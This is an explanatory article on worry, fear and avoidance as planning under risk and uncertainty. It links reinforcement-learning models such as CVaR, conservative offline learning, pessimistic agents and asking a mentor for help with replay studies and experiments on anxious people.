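Both couriers plan in the best order for their own objective. The title of a conference abstract, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (Gagne and Dayan, 2020), makes the same claim about people with an exaggerated aversion to risk. If it is right, the problem is worriers' objective, and teaching them to plan better would not stop them worrying.

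Worriers might instead have an ordinary attitude to risk and overestimate the danger. A courier with ζ at 1 who believed that the chance of a storm was 10% would also start with the storm, because its priority would be 2.0, against 1.8 for the fine day. We therefore can't tell from what a person worries about which explanation is right. Shen and Dayan had the same difficulty with their timid mice.

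### Worry that doesn't end

The courier stops planning once there is a plan, whereas chronic worry often returns to the same disaster without producing a plan. A long list of possible disasters could keep a very risk-averse agent busy, but that would explain moving from one worry to the next better than returning to the same one. Forgetting might help explain the repetition. If the decision to shelter faded from memory overnight, simulating the storm would be worthwhile again the next day.

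The rule also gives no reason to think about a danger that nobody can affect. Someone waiting for the result of a medical test can't change it, so thinking about it has zero gain unless it helps them prepare for what comes afterwards. Under the rule, avoidance should also end worry. If the courier cancelled the trip, the need for every state on the mountain would fall to zero, but people can keep worrying about things they have already arranged to avoid.

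An agent with precommitted CVaR lowers its ζ after good luck, even though the odds ahead haven't changed. Gagne and Dayan describe this as a justified form of the gambler's fallacy. It means the agent should worry more after good luck and less after bad luck. Most people would expect the reverse, though bad luck may also change what a person believes about the danger. Nested CVaR avoids this problem because its ζ never changes.

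Sharp Lab's research summary, *worry as planning*, describes worriers as planning around threats even when this only harms them, and suggests that they may have trouble controlling when they plan. In the lab's task, people learned a map of images in which each move, left or right, from a given image always led to the same next image.

Most people may have some of this trouble. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which the goal switched between seeking a reward and avoiding a punishment. Participants planned more flexibly for rewards than for punishments (p < 0.001). They were also more likely to keep trying to avoid punishment when that was no longer the goal (p = 0.026). This persistence is closer to endless worry than the courier's planning is, and it doesn't require an unusual attitude to risk.

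### Replaying the path to a shock

Animals replay paths to places they fear. The review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes an experiment in which rats explored a track and then received a pair of mild shocks at one end. When they next walked towards that end, they stopped and turned back before reaching it. Just before they turned, their hippocampal cells replayed the route into the shock zone.

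A process simpler than planning could also produce this. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* presents a model that selects what to replay based on how often the animal has experienced each place and how the places connect, without calculating what the animal would gain. Its simulated rat ran 30 laps of a 20-state track before receiving one shock. Replay still entered the shock zone because the rat had spent a lot of time at that end of the track, and it spread the shock's negative value to the states leading there. The simulated rat could therefore learn to avoid the zone without any rule that favoured replaying bad outcomes.

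In people, researchers can detect replay with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded how 28 people's brains responded to each of 14 images, then trained a program to recognise those responses when the images were not on the screen.

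The images formed a map with four paths. On most trials, participants chose between two paths that ended in either a shock symbol or a safety symbol, with probabilities that drifted over time. After every 20 trials, they received three of their outcomes, picked at random. On the other 28% of trials, they chose between the other two paths, which led to the same final images but didn't show the outcome, so they had to work out the danger from the map.

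Participants had six seconds to plan before each choice. Forward replay was strongest about 1.6 seconds in, but it was no stronger for the path they chose than for the one they rejected. If people plan mainly by simulating the worst outcome, it should have been stronger for the more dangerous path. Replay after the outcomes gave the theory more support. About 0.6 seconds after a shock symbol appeared, backward replay was stronger than after a safety symbol, as expected if bad news gives people more to learn about the steps that led to it. However, the backward replay was no more specific to the path they had taken. Wise and colleagues measured only the difference between forward and backward replay, so an apparent increase in one could be a decrease in the other.

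Jessica McFadyen, Yunzhe Liu and Raymond Dolan used MEG to study a harder choice, in which one environment contained both paths to reward and paths to punishment. McFadyen told Medical Xpress (2023) that the study grew out of evidence that rodents replay both kinds of path. Before people decided to avoid the environment, they replayed the rewarding paths more strongly than the punishing ones. Before they decided to enter it, this difference was smaller. On trials where replay favoured the punishing paths, people were more likely to enter when the odds were against them, and this effect was larger in more anxious people.

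McFadyen and colleagues suggest that people simulate the worst outcome of whatever they are about to do, which is missing a reward if they plan to stay out and getting hurt if they plan to go in. This agrees with Gagne and Dayan that bad outcomes are important, but it weakens the link between imagining a danger and avoiding it. In another task, reported by Eran Eldar and colleagues in 2020, people tended to replay bad choices between trials and were then less likely to repeat them. The direction of the effect may depend on whether people are about to act or learning from what they have just done.

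These experiments studied replay that lasts for fractions of a second during a task. Worry can last for hours and usually consists of conscious thoughts, so replay may be only one part of it.

### Thinking more and finding out more

People do plan carefully when planning can protect them. In *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection* (Tashjian, Wise and Mobbs, 2022), 600 people in three experiments travelled through an imaginary forest. In one version of the task, they chose between trees that led to creatures handing out shields against a dragon's flames. Two pairs of trees led to the same two creatures, so someone who planned could apply what they had learned from one pair to the other. People did this more when collecting shields than when collecting rewards or just avoiding flames. This suggests that having some means of protection encourages planning more than a threat alone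 does, though the result may not apply to real danger because the flames only reduced a cash bonus.

Worriers don't necessarily plan further ahead in general. In experiments by Worthy and colleagues (2014), people who worried more gave more weight to immediate rewards, and did worse at a game in which the option with the smaller immediate reward led to larger rewards later. This is compatible with the example of the courier who never looks for the shortcut, since a planner who is thinking about possible disasters may neglect distant gains. The finding would be a problem for any theory that treats worry as simply more planning.

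It is also unclear whether worry makes people look for new information. A very risk-averse agent might think a great deal and explore very little, because it can safely imagine an unfamiliar option but cannot safely try it. *Exploring the unexplored* (Witte, Wise and colleagues, 2024) instead describes worry as a catalyst for exploratory behaviour in anxiety and depression. Both could be true if worriers look for information mainly where looking is safe. Gagne and Dayan mention that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often gather more evidence before deciding, and suggest modelling this as risk aversion too.

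### Training on imagined disasters

In a simulator, a self-driving car that rarely crashes can start every practice run a second before a collision. It can then learn about the danger without actually crashing, which is a clear advantage over fear models that learn only from real catastrophes.

Fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning, which Xiangkun He and colleagues published in 2024, applied this idea to driving. Their car learned a model of the surrounding traffic and used it to predict what would happen if an adversary made things go as badly as possible. It turned the predicted danger into a fear signal, which training kept below a limit. In simulated emergencies, the car drove about as well as 30 certified human drivers. Two driving systems from 2026, one by Rong and colleagues and one by Hu and colleagues, use a similar signal. All of these systems look only a few moments ahead,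 so what they do is closer to fear than to worry.

Other controllers imagine the future each time they act. *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control* (2021) describes one that simulates many possible futures for a sequence of actions, scores the sequence by CVaR and repeats the calculation at the next step. To save work, it fits a bell curve to the simulated returns, and the score then depends only on their mean and standard deviation. With ζ at 0.1,

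score = mean − 1.75 × standard deviation

This shortcut can have the same fault as the variance penalty. The free lottery ticket, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 24, would score about −37, although its true CVaR is 0. An agent with this controller could refuse a harmless opportunity because the bell curve includes losses that occurred in none of its simulations.

*Risk-Prioritized Experience Replay for Stable In-Hand Manipulation* (2026) does the opposite of worrying by training a robot hand mostly on its safer moves. Within each attempt, it replays a move about seven times as often as one that is a hundred times riskier. A hand can learn good technique this way, but an agent that rarely revisits its dangerous moves may forget that they are dangerous, as the deep Q-learners did with the cliff.

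### When the imagined world is too dangerous

Imagined experience can mislead an animal if the model that produces it is inaccurate. In the earlier example, the rat's trips are worth 2 on average, because food is worth 3 and there is a 1% chance of an injury worth −100. If the rat's model puts the chance of injury at 5%, an imaginary trip is worth −2. A rat that learns from 20 imaginary trips for every real one will settle on a value of about −1.8, so it will stay in its burrow and avoid trips that are worth taking. While it stays there, it gets no real experience that could correct the model.

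An accurate model can cause the same trouble if the agent imagines disasters too often. Suppose the model gives the correct chance of injury, but half of the imaginary trips end in injury because those are the most useful to think about. If the agent learns from these trips as though they were a fair sample, it will value a trip at 3 − 50 = −47. Schaul and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking the updates from steps that the agent replays more often than they occur. Each imaginary injury would count for 0.02 of an ordinary update and each safe trip for 1.98, which brings the value back to 2. If people don't make a similar correction, worrying about a disaster could make it seem more likely and therefore more worth worrying about.

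The correction works only if the agent knows how often the disaster really happens. An engineer can check the model's accident rate against records from other machines that have kept making the trip, without sending out the agent that avoids it.

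## Caution when knowledge is thin

An agent has to know the odds before it can average its worst outcomes or correct for imagining disasters too often. A robot that has found a bridge blocked on 100 of 1,000 crossings can estimate the chance of a blockage at about 10%. A robot that has never seen the bridge might also guess 10%, but it is much more likely to be wrong. The second robot faces ignorance rather than risk, because risk means the odds are known.

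People often dislike unknown odds more than known ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think either colour is rarer in the other urn.

### Telling ignorance from chance

More data reduce ignorance but leave chance as it was. If something happens with an unknown probability p, its variance has two parts:

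variance = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

If p is the probability that a coin lands heads, the variance of the next toss is the sum of E[p(1 − p)], which measures chance, and Var(p), which measures ignorance. For an agent that knows nothing about the coin and considers every value of p equally likely, the variance is 0.25, of which 0.167 is chance and 0.083 is ignorance. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, chance accounts for 0.248 and ignorance for only 0.002. The total is still 0.25, so an agent that tracks only the size of its surprises, as associability does, can't tell that it has learned anything.

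Engineers often estimate uncertainty due to limited data by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* for a game with two slot machines, using records that covered only one of them. The models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the machine missing from the records as for the other.

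If all the uncertainty comes from chance, the agent can only accept or decline the gamble. If some of it comes from ignorance, the agent can also try to learn more, provided it can do so safely.

### Fear of the new

An animal that meets something unfamiliar has no experience of it, so its behaviour depends on the value it starts with. If neophobia is a low starting value, it can last for many encounters even when the unfamiliar thing is good. Suppose an unfamiliar berry is worth 1, but the animal initially values it at −2 and values walking past at 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the berry's estimated value rises above zero only after five tastes. An animal that always picked the option it valued more would never taste the berry. With softmax choice and a temperature of 1, the animal would taste it on 12% of first encounters and would need about 22 encounters on average to complete the five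 tastes.

The low starting value may even be accurate for a first taste. If one in five new kinds of berry is poisonous and worth −14, and the others are worth 1, the average is 0.2 × (−14) + 0.8 × 1 = −2. But an animal that survives the poison can avoid that kind afterwards and keep eating the good kinds. If each good kind provides 20 more meals worth 1 each, trying a new kind is worth −2 + 0.8 × 20 = 14 on average. Refusing all new berries would then be over-avoidance, unless the poison kills.

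Mahajan and Seymour cite studies that link this low starting value to dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum. They also explain that a single fixed starting value is not enough, because animals exploring something new approach and retreat repeatedly, whereas a value that rose with each safe visit would make them steadily bolder. In a more recent proposal, the animal has several sets of values with different starting points, and its current belief about the threat determines how much each set counts. The animal can then become wary again without losing what it has learned. Mahajan and Seymour warn that inherited assumptions can still do harm if they apply too broadly or fail to change when the environment becomes safer.

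### Waiting before approaching

Animals also hesitate before approaching food that might be dangerous, even when they end up taking it. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, showed that waiting can be the best strategy, despite the risk of losing the food, if danger tends to arrive with food and leave sooner. For example, a predator might notice the same food and lose interest when no prey turns up.

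Suppose food is worth 10 and the chance that it is still there after t seconds is e^(−0.2t). An attack has a harm of 20, and its probability starts at 0.5 and falls faster, as 0.5e^(−t). The expected payoff from approaching at time t is

10e^(−0.2t) − 20 × 0.5e^(−t)

The animal does best by waiting two seconds, which is worth about 5.3, whereas approaching at once is worth 0. If the harm doubles to 40, the best delay rises to 2.9 seconds. But if the danger stays constant, the animal should approach immediately or not at all, however great the harm. This gave Bach a way to test the theory, because only an animal that expects the danger to fade should wait longer when the potential harm is greater.

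In the first experiment, 20 people played a computer game in which they left a safe square to collect tokens near a sleeping predator. The tokens vanished after 1.25 seconds on average. If the predator woke while a player was outside, the player lost all the tokens collected in that round. The three predators had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of waking in any tenth of a second that the player was outside. These chances never changed, so waiting did not make the trip safer. Each extra tenth of a second also gave the token about an 8% chance of vanishing.

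People went out less often when the predator was more dangerous or they had more tokens to lose, as they should. When they did go, they also took longer to start. The delay did not make them more accurate, so greater care in moving does not explain it well. A hard decision does not explain it well either, because they could have decided whether to go before each token appeared. Bach found the same pattern in three more experiments with about 20 people each. One replaced the predator with electrical interference, which shortened the average delay from 576 to 501 milliseconds but did not remove the effect of threat. In another, people used a joystick, and the delay came before the movement began.

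The results fit the idea that people come to the experiments already assuming that danger fades with time. For each experiment, Bach could construct such an assumption that reproduced the general trend, but acknowledged that this does not prove the players held it. An automatic tendency to hesitate could also have contributed. In most of the experiments, players had 270 rounds to learn that the danger was constant, so whatever caused the delay was slow to change. A robot that copied the delay would benefit only where dangers fade faster than opportunities.

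### Learning from records alone

An engineer must choose what an agent assumes about the unknown, and the choice matters most when the agent can't experiment. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as the logs of other robots, before it acts.

An ordinary Q-learner overrates actions that are missing from the records. Its values for those actions are guesses, some too high and some too low, and the "max" in its update selects the highest. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all worth 0, and the errors in the guesses have a standard deviation of 1. The highest guess averages about 1.5, so the agent overrates the state by that much. The update then passes the error to earlier states, where another "max" can add to it. An offline agent can't correct the error by trying the overrated action and observing the result.

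*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares methods for learning a simulated hopping task from an expert's records. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, a standard learner scored 0.7, while a program that simply copied the expert scored 109.0.

Conservative reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming low values where evidence is scarce. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty, u, from each estimate:

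cautious value = Q(s, a) − κu(s, a)

Here κ is the weight on ignorance and is unrelated to the κ in the associability rule. Suppose the records contain 400 trips along a main road, worth 5 on average, and four along a side road, worth 7 on average. If the values of single trips have a standard deviation of 4 on both roads, the standard errors of the averages are 0.2 and 2. With κ at 2, the main road scores 4.6 and the side road 3.0, so the agent takes the main road. If there were 100 side-road trips with the same average, the side road would score 6.2 and the agent would take it.

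Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, does not need an estimate of uncertainty. While it fits the Q-values to the records, it also tries to keep down the following penalty:

α × (average Q of actions the agent favours − average Q of actions in the records)

The weight α here is not associability. The penalty pushes down the values of actions that the agent likes but rarely sees in the records, and pushes up the values of common ones. In a simple table of values, each update gives

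Q(s, a) = ordinary target − α[π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1]

where π is the agent's probability of choosing the action and π_data is the action's share of the records. Suppose 90% of the records show action A, with a target of 5, and 10% show action B, with a target of 7. If the agent picks B 90% of the time and α is 0.5, the value of B falls by 4 to 3, and the value of A rises to about 5.4. The agent now prefers A. As its choices come to resemble the records, the penalty shrinks, and it reaches zero when they match.

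Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the agent will not overestimate the average value of its own policy, although it may still overestimate single actions. The α needed for this falls as the records grow. With α fixed, more records do not by themselves reduce the penalty, because it depends on an action's share of the records and not on how often the action appears. B would lose just as much value if its 10% share amounted to 100,000 trips.

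The method worked best on mixed records. When the records of the hopping task combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, while the best of the other methods scored 11.1. In harder mazes, the agent had to piece together a route from parts of different journeys. The method reached the goal at least some of the time in every one of these mazes, while the others nearly always failed. Pessimism therefore increased reward in these tests, because the alternative was to trust bad guesses. The gains were small on records from a single policy.

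### Planning for several possible worlds

Another approach is to plan with a set of models that all fit the evidence. A robust Markov decision process chooses the policy whose average return is highest under the least favourable model in the set:

max over policies π of [min over models m of V(π, m)]

Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 10 if it is open and −10 if it is blocked, and a detour is always worth 4. The robot's best estimate of the chance of a blockage is 10%, which makes the bridge worth 8 on average. If its few records are compatible with any chance from 2% to 40%, the bridge is worth only 2 under the least favourable model, so the robot takes the detour. If more records narrow the range to between 7% and 14%, the bridge is worth at least 7.2 and the robot crosses. Heger's worst-case agent would refuse the bridge however much data it had, because a blockage would always remain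 possible.

Mahajan and Seymour explain that the designer usually specifies the robot's range of models, often from the margin of error around each estimate. This can make the robot very cautious over a long journey. Suppose the route crosses ten bridges, each with an estimated 2% chance of being blocked and a plausible maximum of 10%. The robot has an 82% chance of finding them all open according to the estimates, but only 35% under the least favourable model, in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues describe such methods as highly conservative.

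In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) applied the same principle to disasters the designer has not thought of. Their agent considers a possibly infinite list of world models and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each. A 95% pessimistic agent takes the most probable models until they account for more than 95% of its belief, then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

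Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent's three leading models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8%. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in these models, and a careful plan is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that is 85% pessimistic needs only the top two models, so it picks the bold plan. An agent that is 95% pessimistic also needs the third, so it picks the careful plan.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by its belief in each. It defers if the mentor's expected value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability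 of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has not happened before. Consider a model that agrees with the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model before the event, because until then its predictions are the same as those of the true model. While the agent takes the model into account, any action that triggers the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. If the model has a prior probability of w, then

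probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − pessimism) / w

If w is 0.001, an agent that is 99.999% pessimistic has at most a 1% chance of causing the event over its whole lifetime. At 95% pessimism, the formula gives an upper bound of 50, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The theorem assumes that the true world is on the agent's list and that a program with limited time and memory could recognise the event. It gives no protection if the mentor causes the disaster. The performance results don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and a computer could run the full agent only with a very simple set of models. The agent also doesn't need to know that an event is bad to avoid being the first to cause it, so it is just as reluctant to be the first to cause a good one.

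### Asking before acting

An agent needs some help of this kind if its mistakes can be permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. It may ruin itself by trying either action, and it has no basis for avoiding one rather than the other. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper they build on, explains that learning by trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible.

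The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. A learning program proposes an action, and the agent looks for a similar situation in which a mentor took that action. If it finds one, it usually takes the action. If the nearest such situation is too different, it asks the mentor what to do, follows the answer and remembers it. It also occasionally asks at random, which improves the program's proposals.

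Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average shortfall per step, compared with the mentor, tends to zero over time, and so does the proportion of steps on which it asks. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they give a rate. If n numbers describe each situation, both the total shortfall and the total number of questions over T steps grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million steps and n = 1, this is about 32,000, or 3% of the steps. For n = 10, it is about 530,000, or 53%, and the proportion would not fall to 10% until the agent had taken 10²² steps. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show why Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

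More practical work studies when an agent should ask for help. Questions take up someone's time, so an agent can be too avoidant by asking too often. As with fleeing from a predator, the right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a false alarm. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this judgement in which an agent trains without an expert and then must decide, in unfamiliar conditions, when to hand control to one.

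Training seems to help agents judge when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compared a learned rule for alerting a human with simpler ones, including a fixed threshold. In simulation, robots that used the learned rule explored more ground, recovered faster and made more progress per alert. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested AI agents on database and software tasks. After training, the agents asked more of the questions they needed to, and a larger share of their questions were necessary. Agents trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, so they had probably learned something general about recognising what they didn't know.

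### How pessimism preserves ignorance

An agent with no mentor can reduce its ignorance only by trying things, and many exploration methods encourage this by adding the uncertainty instead of subtracting it:

optimistic value = Q(s, a) + κu(s, a)

With κ at 2, the side road with four recorded trips scores 7 + 4 = 11 and the main road scores 5.4, so the agent takes the side road. If the road is bad, the agent will find out on the trip and lower its estimate. A pessimistic agent that wrongly avoids the road collects no evidence of its mistake. But an optimistic agent will also try dangerous options because they are unfamiliar, so optimism is suitable only where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

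With the slot machines that Ni and colleagues used, how much an agent loses through pessimism depends on how many times it can play. The familiar machine pays out half the time, and the agent has no data on the other. If it can play only once, it can't use anything it learns, so it loses nothing on average by choosing the familiar machine. Suppose instead that it can play 100 times and that ten tries are enough to identify the better machine. Trying the unfamiliar machine then loses about three payouts if that machine pays out 20% of the time, and gains about 30 if it pays out 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues found that an agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tried the unfamiliar machine, while an agent without a penalty tried it briefly and then kept to the better of the two. If an engineer later retrained the pessimistic agent on its own records, those records would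 still contain no data on the unfamiliar machine.

Conservative methods perform worse when the records are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert records with random behaviour in two simulated movement tasks, and the performance of conservative Q-learning fell as the share of random behaviour grew. This is to be expected, because the method's penalty draws the agent towards whatever is common in the records. The paper proposes setting a tolerance for how far the agent may depart from the recorded behaviour and relaxing the penalty to match, while still keeping the estimated values below the true ones.

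Ni and colleagues removed the penalty. Their agent, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on the records and learns a policy that does well on average across them. The policy takes into account everything that has happened so far in an episode, so the agent can adjust once it starts acting. To avoid overrating untried actions, it simulates long sequences, often of several hundred steps, so that an error in the estimated value at the end matters less. With γ at 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 8% after 256. The agent stops simulating when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. This limits how far it relies on the models, but it does not make the agent avoid untried actions.

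They then added penalties of different sizes to test how pessimism affected the same agent. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Penalty for uncertainty | Movement, 12 tasks | Movement with less varied records, 9 tasks | Robot arm, 3 tasks | Maze, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
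| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The heaviest penalty reduced the score in every column, but the comparison favours the agent without a penalty because Ni and colleagues had chosen the other settings to suit it. Pessimism can still work in mazes. Across all six maze tasks, the best conservative method that learned a model scored 64.9, compared with 28.8 for NEUBAY.

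In each of the four groups of tasks, the best conservative method had a higher average score than NEUBAY, though NEUBAY achieved the highest scores to date on seven of the 33 datasets. It did best where the data were poor or fairly varied. Where the data showed reasonably good behaviour but little variety, it was among the best methods on only three of 15 tasks. On one of those tasks, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

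The right amount of pessimism depends on the records, but it is hard to choose from the records alone. Ni and colleagues chose each agent's settings by testing it in the true environment, as is usual. An engineer who could not safely run those tests would have to set the penalty without knowing whether it was preventing accidents or only stopping the agent from finding something better.

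## Which of these mechanisms anxious people show

All the models described so far can make a simulated agent avoid things, but anxious people may avoid things for other reasons. To test whether a model explains their avoidance, researchers ask people to play a simple game, find the model's parameter values that best reproduce each person's choices, and check whether those values differ between more and less anxious people.

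### Slow to learn what is safe

Too much fear could come from learning about danger too fast or from learning about safety too slowly. *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction* (Kerr, Purves and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with a smartphone app. Participants wore headphones and watched two coloured circles appear one at a time. A loud, unpleasant noise followed one circle on nine of its twelve appearances and never followed the other. After a ten-minute break, each circle appeared another 18 times without any noise. Each time a circle appeared, participants rated how strongly they expected the noise. They also completed the GAD-7, a seven-question measure of anxiety symptoms.

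The researchers compared 28 versions of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The best had five learning rates, so it could represent a person who learns quickly from a noise and slowly from its absence. Among the 145 people who followed the instructions closely enough, those with more anxiety symptoms took longer to learn that the second circle was safe. They also took longer to stop expecting the noise after the first circle once the noises had ended. Both correlations were about −0.2. Kerr and colleagues had predicted that anxious people would also learn faster from the noise itself, but found no such link (a correlation of −0.07).

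A correlation of −0.2 means that anxiety accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. But large differences in learning rate would matter. With a learning rate of 0.3, the rat in the earlier example needed ten safe trials to bring its fear from 0.66 to below 0.02. With a rate of 0.15, it would need 22.

The correlations strengthened to about −0.33 among the 88 people who had kept the volume at maximum and noticed which circle came before the noise. Inattention may have hidden part of the effect in the larger group, but these 88 were a small, selected share of the 235 participants. People with more symptoms of depression were also slower to lose their fear. In the larger group, the results depended on what the anxiety and depression scores had in common, and anxiety by itself predicted neither learning rate. The modelling also added little in such a simple task, because each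 person's average ratings were related to anxiety almost as strongly as their learning rates.

### Holding back under threat

Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, had 43 unmedicated people with mood or anxiety disorders and 58 healthy people do the go/no-go task, in which they could win or lose points. In half of the blocks, participants saw a red screen and a warning that an electric shock could come at any time, whatever they did. Only four shocks came in 480 trials.

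In the best-fitting model, one parameter, the avoidance bias, measured how strongly a predicted loss held people back from pressing. It was higher in the patients (p = 0.042). The difference was clear under threat (p = 0.006) but not in the safe blocks (p = 0.17). These p-values don't measure how large the differences were.

Other results from the experiment are less supportive. Neither group's bias rose significantly under threat in separate analyses of each group, and the bias had no reliable link to how anxious people said they were. A model that treated everyone as one population also fitted better than one that treated patients and controls as separate populations. Mkrtchian and colleagues point out that fitting a single population pulls people's parameter estimates closer together, which makes real group differences harder to detect.

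Researchers have also looked for the same bias by making ordinary volunteers anxious. In *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition*, the threat of a shock made about 60 people more accurate at withholding a response, by 0.46 standard deviations, and slower to respond when they should. *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance* reports a later version of the go/no-go task with two actions, one for approach and one for withdrawal. As expected, threat made people worse at approaching to avoid a loss than at approaching to win. But the fitted models did not show the expected rise in bias. The only parameter that credibly differed was the randomness of people's choices, and only when they were safe.

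The mix of patients may matter too. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* cites studies that found more passive avoidance in people with generalised or social anxiety but weaker Pavlovian biases in people with depression. Of the 43 patients in the 2017 experiment, 27 had both generalised anxiety disorder and depression, so the two effects could have partly cancelled each other out.

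### Feeling anxious without avoiding more

Anxiety does the most damage when people give up something they want in order to feel safe. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023), about 370 people chose between two pictures 200 times. One picture paid out more often but sometimes also set off a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound, which the other never did. The chances of these outcomes drifted, so people had to keep learning. About 630 others did the same task in a replication.

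People who said the task had made them more anxious chose the risky picture slightly less often, and so earned less. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about −0.075 in both samples, which means the more anxious of two randomly chosen participants would be the more avoidant one about 54% of the time. In the fitted model, anxious people avoided the risky picture more because they gave punishment more weight relative to reward (τ of about −0.10 in both samples). They also seemed to learn more slowly from the screams, though this did not explain their avoidance.

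People who reported more symptoms of anxiety or depression on the questionnaires felt more anxious during the task, but they did not avoid the risky picture more in either sample. People who were unwilling to experience unpleasant emotions avoided it more in the first sample, but not in the second. Severe symptoms were uncommon in both samples, and Yamamori and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden a link between symptoms and avoidance.

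However, Yamamori and Robinson describe a patient study with a similar result. Participants decided whether to put up with unpleasant images and sounds for money. Those who minded the images and sounds more, relative to the money, felt more anxious during the task. Patients with anxiety or depression did not mind them more than healthy people did, but they were less certain about their decisions.

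Worry may make people more likely to keep avoiding punishments that no longer count. People often did this in the experiment where the goal kept switching between seeking reward and avoiding punishment. The current goal stayed on the screen while they chose, so they had no reason to forget it or to believe that the punishment still mattered. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that, among the 192 participants, this habit was stronger in those who worried more, but not in those with physical symptoms of anxiety or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The researchers describe this link as preliminary because it came from an exploratory analysis.

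### Disliking risk or disliking losses

A person who turns down a gamble may dislike not knowing what will happen, or may dislike losing. Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, separated these reasons by offering two kinds of 50:50 gamble. In one kind, people could win or lose money. In the other, they could win or get nothing, so a dislike of losses could not affect their choice. The model was

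value of gamble = 0.5 × gain^ρ − 0.5 × λ × loss^ρ

If ρ (rho) is below 1, doubling a prize less than doubles its value, and people prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. (This λ is unrelated to the fear factor.)

Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025) later ran a version of the task online with people from the general population (*Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*). The table shows the average parameters in both studies.

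| Group | ρ (lower means more averse to risk) | λ (higher means more averse to losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Charpentier: 25 people with generalised anxiety disorder | 0.56 | 2.01 |
| Charpentier: 23 healthy people | 0.88 | 2.07 |
| Ferrari: 54 people with high anxiety | 0.95 | 2.54 |
| Ferrari: 61 people with low anxiety | 0.92 | 2.13 |

In the first study, the anxious group was more averse to risk, by 0.72 standard deviations, but no more averse to losses (0.04). Someone with the anxious group's average ρ would trade a 50:50 chance of £20 or nothing for about £5.85, while someone with the healthy group's average ρ would want about £9.06. In the second study, the anxious group was more averse to losses, by about 0.43 standard deviations, but no more averse to risk. Ferrari and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a difference in risk aversion as large as the first study's.

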